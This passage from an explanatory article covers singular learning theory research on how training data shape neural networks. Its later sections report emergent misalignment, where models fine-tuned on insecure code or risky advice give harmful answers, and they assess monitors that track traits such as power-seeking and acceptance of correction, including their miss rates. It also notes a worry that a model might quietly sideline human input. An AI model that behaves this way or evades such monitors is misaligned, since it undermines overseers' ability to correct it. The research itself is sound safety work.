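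- During LM4, the multigram heads in the second layer began to draw more heavily on the output of those in the first, and all the first-layer multigram heads showed the same reversal.

Together these make a good case that the two layers cooperate. The refined LLC contributed by suggesting where to look, which is roughly the role hoped for in the 2023 agenda. However, the nested-bracket test used artificial sentences, and the model is tiny by current standards. Hoogland told Filan that the circuit seems as fundamental as the induction circuit, but that the group still didn't fully understand the model.

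The paper puts less emphasis on sudden, network-wide transitions. The attention heads it studies develop at different times, so one stage of the whole network can contain several overlapping changes. Researchers can follow one component at a time, which helps with the 2023 worry that transitions might be too frequent or too large to be useful. Wang and colleagues propose the broader goal of matching up four kinds of structure: patterns in the data, the geometry of the loss, the order in which things develop during training, and the circuits in the finished model.

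Van Wingerden presented this work on 27 May 2025 at a workshop at the University of Amsterdam, in a half-hour talk called "Differentiation of Attention Heads". The talk's abstract repeats the paper's almost word for word, so it contains no separate statement of van Wingerden's own views.

### Kosoy's review and the answers to it

Around the end of 2024, Vanessa Kosoy reviewed the July 2023 agenda of Hoogland and colleagues for LessWrong's annual look back at older posts. Kosoy considered it one of the most interesting alignment agendas because its goal is to understand deep learning directly, using a suitable mathematical tool. Kosoy wanted to put generalisation ahead of phase transitions, partly because a sufficiently universal theory of generalisation might help researchers infer human values from behaviour, which also comes from a learning process.

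Timaeus had already moved some way towards studying generalisation. In February 2024 it announced a research direction called structural generalisation, about how a model's internal structures affect its predictions when the inputs change. Hoogland explained to Filan in October that developmental interpretability follows the geometry around a model over the course of training, but researchers can also take a single checkpoint and study how the geometry changes with the data used to measure it, which doesn't require any transitions. He said Timaeus was only starting on that work, so it had few results in 2024.

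One of the two missing pieces that the review identified in SLT concerned the gap between Bayesian inference and SGD. Kosoy suggested extending the theory to a practical learning method, perhaps a sampling procedure that approaches the Bayesian answer over time, and looking for a geometric quantity that determines how long this takes. Hoogland described much of the group's work as finding out how far the Bayesian predictions carry over to SGD.

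The best evidence on that question came soon afterwards from *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025). The researchers trained models on a limited set of regression problems and varied the size of the set. A model could either memorise the set or learn a general method that also works on new problems. The choice between the two was a principal axis of the models' development, and a changing trade-off between loss and LLC partly explained it, much as the free energy formula would for a Bayesian learner. This makes the analogy with Bayesian learning more credible in one small setting. It doesn't supply the extension of the theory that Kosoy asked for, and the paper's conclusion leaves the true principles behind the development of structure for future research.

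The other missing piece was an account of what makes neural networks special. SLT applies to singular models in general, and Kosoy wanted to know why particular architectures, such as transformers, work so well. Timaeus's closest plan was to study what kinds of solution networks tend to favour, a research direction called the geometry of program synthesis. Timaeus hoped it would eventually help explain goal-directedness and power-seeking, and said in February 2024 that the work would take several years.

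## 2025 and 2026: from detecting changes to shaping them through data

By early 2025, the researchers around Timaeus had broadened their question from when a network changes to which training data lead to which behaviour. The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) made the case for this approach. Van Wingerden is not listed in its February 2025 byline, but a later list of its co-authors includes him, so the paper is better evidence of the group's thinking than of his own.

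Developers align a model mainly by choosing what to train it on, such as examples of good answers, human preferences between pairs of answers, or a set of written principles. Alignment training uses much the same architectures and optimisers as capability training, so the main difference is the data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call this use of data an indirect form of programming. The data shape the loss landscape, which guides learning. Learning produces the network's structure, which determines how the network behaves on new inputs. Developers choose the data and can test some of the behaviour, but they understand little of the steps in between.

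### Why good data may not be enough

Two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently on new inputs. The paper also argues that training may settle on something other than the intended behaviour, even if the data single that behaviour out by giving it the lowest possible loss.

Human values are full of exceptions, so a network that has really learnt them is probably complex. A shortcut that complies in most situations has a slightly higher loss but a lower λ. By the free energy formula, the posterior favours the shortcut as long as

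n / log n < Δλ / ΔL

where Δλ is the extra complexity of the intended solution and ΔL is its advantage in loss. In the earlier example of solutions A and B, the simpler one won until about 4,170 data points. With the same Δλ of 5, a shortcut that fails only in rare situations, so that ΔL is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, wins until about 670,000. Shortcuts that rarely fail are therefore the hardest to train away, and a rare failure can still be a disastrous one.

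Whether the simplest solution is dangerous depends on the data, so the theory does not imply that simple solutions are bad. In the regression experiments of *Dynamics of Transient Structure*, the simpler solution was the one that worked on new problems, and some models learned it first and later switched to memorisation.

Models can also learn unwanted lessons from accurate data. As AI systems improve, their training data may increasingly show that people make worse decisions than machines. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that a model that learns this could sideline human input without openly contradicting it.

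They call for progress in both "reading", which means inferring a network's structure and how it will generalise, and "writing", or patterning, which means choosing data to produce the structure one wants. They answer the objection that trial and error has worked well so far by pointing out that it also worked for steam engines until engineers pushed them to higher pressures and temperatures. Accidents followed, and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. The analogy supports wanting a theory but doesn't show that one will arrive in time, and they concede that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach. Reinforcement learning makes the problem harder because the model's own actions help determine the data it learns from.

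### Measuring larger models

In its review of 2024, published in February 2025, Timaeus adopted the same division into reading and writing, and expected the writing to take longer. It also reported applying its methods to models with billions of parameters, "eliminating our main concerns around tractability", whereas scale had been one of its main uncertainties a year earlier. Even for large models, a few hundred samples usually gave consistent measurements, and techniques from ordinary optimisers made the results less sensitive to the sampler's settings. Timaeus planned to apply its methods to models with tens of billions of parameters during 2025.

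The compressibility paper that van Wingerden co-wrote matters because consistent measurements can still be wrong. Urdshals and colleagues compressed Pythia models mainly by quantisation, which rounds every parameter to one of a limited set of evenly spaced values. Using fewer values makes the model smaller but raises its loss. For each checkpoint, they looked for the coarsest grid of values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5 nats. In their theory, the number of bits needed per parameter should grow in proportion to the LLC, because a solution with a higher LLC occupies a smaller volume, and the rounded parameters need a finer grid to stay inside it.

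Linear fits between grid size and LLC were very good (R² = 0.98), although they left out some checkpoints. The tolerance of 0.5 nats is substantial, since a rise of that size divides the probability the model gives to the correct token by about 1.65 on average, but other tolerances gave similar results. According to the paper's contribution statement, van Wingerden ran the initial searches for sampler settings, contributed to the implementation and managed the experimental infrastructure. Lau developed the theory and Murfet led the project.

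Urdshals and colleagues are more guarded than Timaeus had been eight months earlier. Estimating the LLC of a large model had become practical, but they say the main limitations are the estimates' sensitivity to settings and the likely gap between estimated and true values. The project's safety motive was also very different from the original one. Timaeus wanted to know how small a stolen copy of a model could be, since a smaller file is easier to smuggle out.

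### From kinds of data to parts of a network

The refined LLC had shown that one induction head mattered more for code than another. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which van Wingerden did not co-author, developed a finer tool called the susceptibility. It measures how one component of a network would respond if the training data contained slightly more of a given kind of data. The name comes from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility is how strongly it responds to a magnetic field.

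For an attention head and a particular token in its context, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Here φ is the rise in overall loss when only that head's parameters vary, ℓ is the loss on the chosen token, and L is the average loss. To estimate χ, Baker and colleagues take the same noisy steps as for the LLC but move only that head. If the steps that raise the overall loss also raise the loss on this token more than on a typical one, χ is negative and the head helps to predict the token. If they tend to lower the loss on the token, χ is positive and the head suppresses it. The method needs no retraining, but the result holds only for small changes in the data.

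Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for all 16 heads of the 3-million-parameter language model and looked for the main patterns of variation. The largest pattern, which accounted for over 95 per cent of the variance in both layers, related to where words begin and end. The second separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others in each of four training runs. It accounted for only 1.8 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 0.4 per cent in the second, and the researchers could recognise it because earlier work had already identified the circuit. A pattern that small would be easy to overlook in an unfamiliar network.

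Later work suggests that susceptibilities can also reveal structure that nobody specified in advance. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used them to sort tokens into 510 interpretable clusters in a 14-million-parameter Pythia model. About half match features found by sparse autoencoders, a more established interpretability tool. The clusters stayed coherent when measured with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

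### Steering what a network learns

Susceptibilities predict how a change in the data will change the network's structure. In *Patterning*, George Wang and Murfet inverted them to find the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired structure.

Wang and Murfet first tried this on the induction circuit. They used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to it, mostly in repeated sequences, and retrained the model with those tokens at zero, one, two or four times their usual weight. At zero, induction heads hardly formed. At four times the usual weight, they formed sooner, and models often had three of them, while ordinary models typically had one. This confirms the prediction, but anyone who knew what induction heads do could have guessed that removing the reward for predicting repeated sequences would prevent them from forming.

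In the second, more impressive experiment, small transformers learnt to judge whether a string of brackets is properly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting the brackets. Testing a network on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learnt, because only a network that checks nesting gets them right. Networks retrained on the original data averaged 31 per cent on this test, and most of them counted.

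Wang and Murfet then looked for training examples that would raise the LLC of one solution more than the other. Strings that are properly nested except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end raised the LLC of the nesting solution. After they added more of these, all 100 retrained networks learnt to count, and the average fell to 0.4 per cent. A different set of strings, meant to make counting more complex, raised the average to 50 per cent, but for an unplanned reason. They lowered the LLC of both solutions, and lowered that of nesting more. Wang and Murfet suspect that the changes in the data were too large for a method designed for small ones.

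Both rules give the same answer on every added string, so training accuracy could not have shown which rule a network was learning. *You Are What You Eat* warned about this situation. Here the researchers could influence which rule the network learned, though they were much more successful at producing the inferior one. They knew both solutions in advance, which nobody does for a language model's values. They also made all their changes before training began and left adjustments during training for later, so neither experiment used developmental stages to decide when to intervene.

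*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (November 2026) applied the method outside language. It used susceptibilities to find the most informative training data for a transformer that models percolation, the way random connections spread across a lattice, and tested that choice by retraining the transformer.

The clearest evidence that data affect alignment itself comes from a much blunter intervention. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports training 6.9-billion-parameter language models with varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra synthetic documents about well-behaved AI cut misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent, while extra documents about misaligned AI raised them. Later training weakened the effects but did not eliminate them. This supports the premise that data shape alignment, in models about 2,000 times larger than the one in the induction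 experiment. It also lends some support to the rival view that trial and error may be enough, since simply adding more documents of the right kind reduced misalignment.

### Does misbehaviour arrive suddenly?

The original hope was that dangerous changes would be detectable inside a network early enough for someone to act. Emergent misalignment offers a way to test this. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o (training it further) on insecure code also led it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Fine-tuning is short enough for researchers to check the model at many points along the way.

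Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In one run of the larger, DeepSeek-V3.1, alignment barely changed until step 8 of 40, then deteriorated sharply. By that step the model had acquired 93 per cent of the skill it was being trained on. Across the seven runs with misalignment, stopping at the last safe checkpoint preserved 93 per cent of the skill on average.

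That looks like a sudden change, but each run had only about eight checkpoints. Schreiber and Goldstein also counted a checkpoint as safe if its alignment was not significantly worse than that of a model trained on secure code, so they could miss the early part of a slow decline. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) points towards gradual change. In most of its experiments, misalignment rose logarithmically as the training loss fell. The change could still look abrupt over time, because in some runs the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off.

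A separate question is whether anything inside the network changes before its behavior does. Edward Turner and colleagues reported a sharp internal transition in 2025, and Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce it in a 14-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned the model alternately on risky and sound financial advice, training only a small set of added parameters, and tracked the direction in which these moved. The direction turned suddenly around step 200 of the first phase, but this did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers or recur in later phases. The direction kept fluctuating whether the model was getting better or worse.

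They also found that the results of such experiments are easy to misread. At first, about 40 examples of sound advice seemed to correct the model, and a second round of bad advice had little effect. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, had more success by deciding in advance to track seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and willingness to accept correction. To find a direction for each trait, they compared the model's internal activity under instructions to show the trait with its activity under instructions to do the opposite. Every ten steps of fine-tuning, they measured how far the model had moved in each direction. A statistical model fitted to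 earlier runs used these seven measurements to predict the rate of misaligned answers, and a predicted rate of 6 per cent triggered an alarm.

On three held-out datasets, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the monitor missed 1.8 per cent of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came at or before the checkpoint where the measured misbehaviour crossed the threshold. Because that count includes runs where both happened at the same checkpoint, it is better evidence for the monitor as a less resource-intensive substitute for behavioural tests than as an early warning. The monitor also requires data from earlier dangerous runs, and may need recalibrating for a new model or training method.

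Neither team measured the LLC, so these results test the general hope that internal measurements can give warning, but not the SLT version of it. Nghiem and colleagues did run into a problem the LLC also has, that a single number can't distinguish a dangerous change from a harmless one. Two runs of one model had moved equally far along the main direction of change, yet one gave 4 per cent misaligned answers and the other 29 per cent. Only the full set of seven measurements separated them. In SLT, the nearest equivalent to that set would be susceptibilities to carefully chosen kinds of text.

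### Knobs without settings

In its June 2026 launch post, Resolution says that researchers may be able to use SLT to work out when to intervene to influence a model's behaviour ("the knobs"), but not to decide what that behaviour should be. For that, Resolution looks to scalable oversight, a family of methods, such as debate between AI systems, that help people judge work they could not check unaided.

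In 2023, Hoogland, van Wingerden and their colleagues hoped to detect a dangerous transition, work out what it had produced, and prevent it or abort the run. The launch post does not promise this. It describes a collection of research bets, any of which could fail, and disclaims any aim of understanding deep learning completely. Training phases are still part of the plan, because Resolution expects learning theory to help show which periods of training matter most. Studying them is now meant to show when changing the data would do the most good, as well as to warn of danger.

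That claim about timing still needs to be tested. The interventions in *Patterning* all came before training. Schreiber and Goldstein showed that timing can matter, since stopping early usually avoided the harm, but they found when to stop by testing behaviour.

Resolution has since announced a grant of up to $160 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, with $52 million of it conditional on hiring and computing needs. Resolution intends to spend part of the grant on small and medium-sized experiments and rules out large training runs, so it will need AI companies' cooperation to try any of its methods for shaping a frontier model during training.
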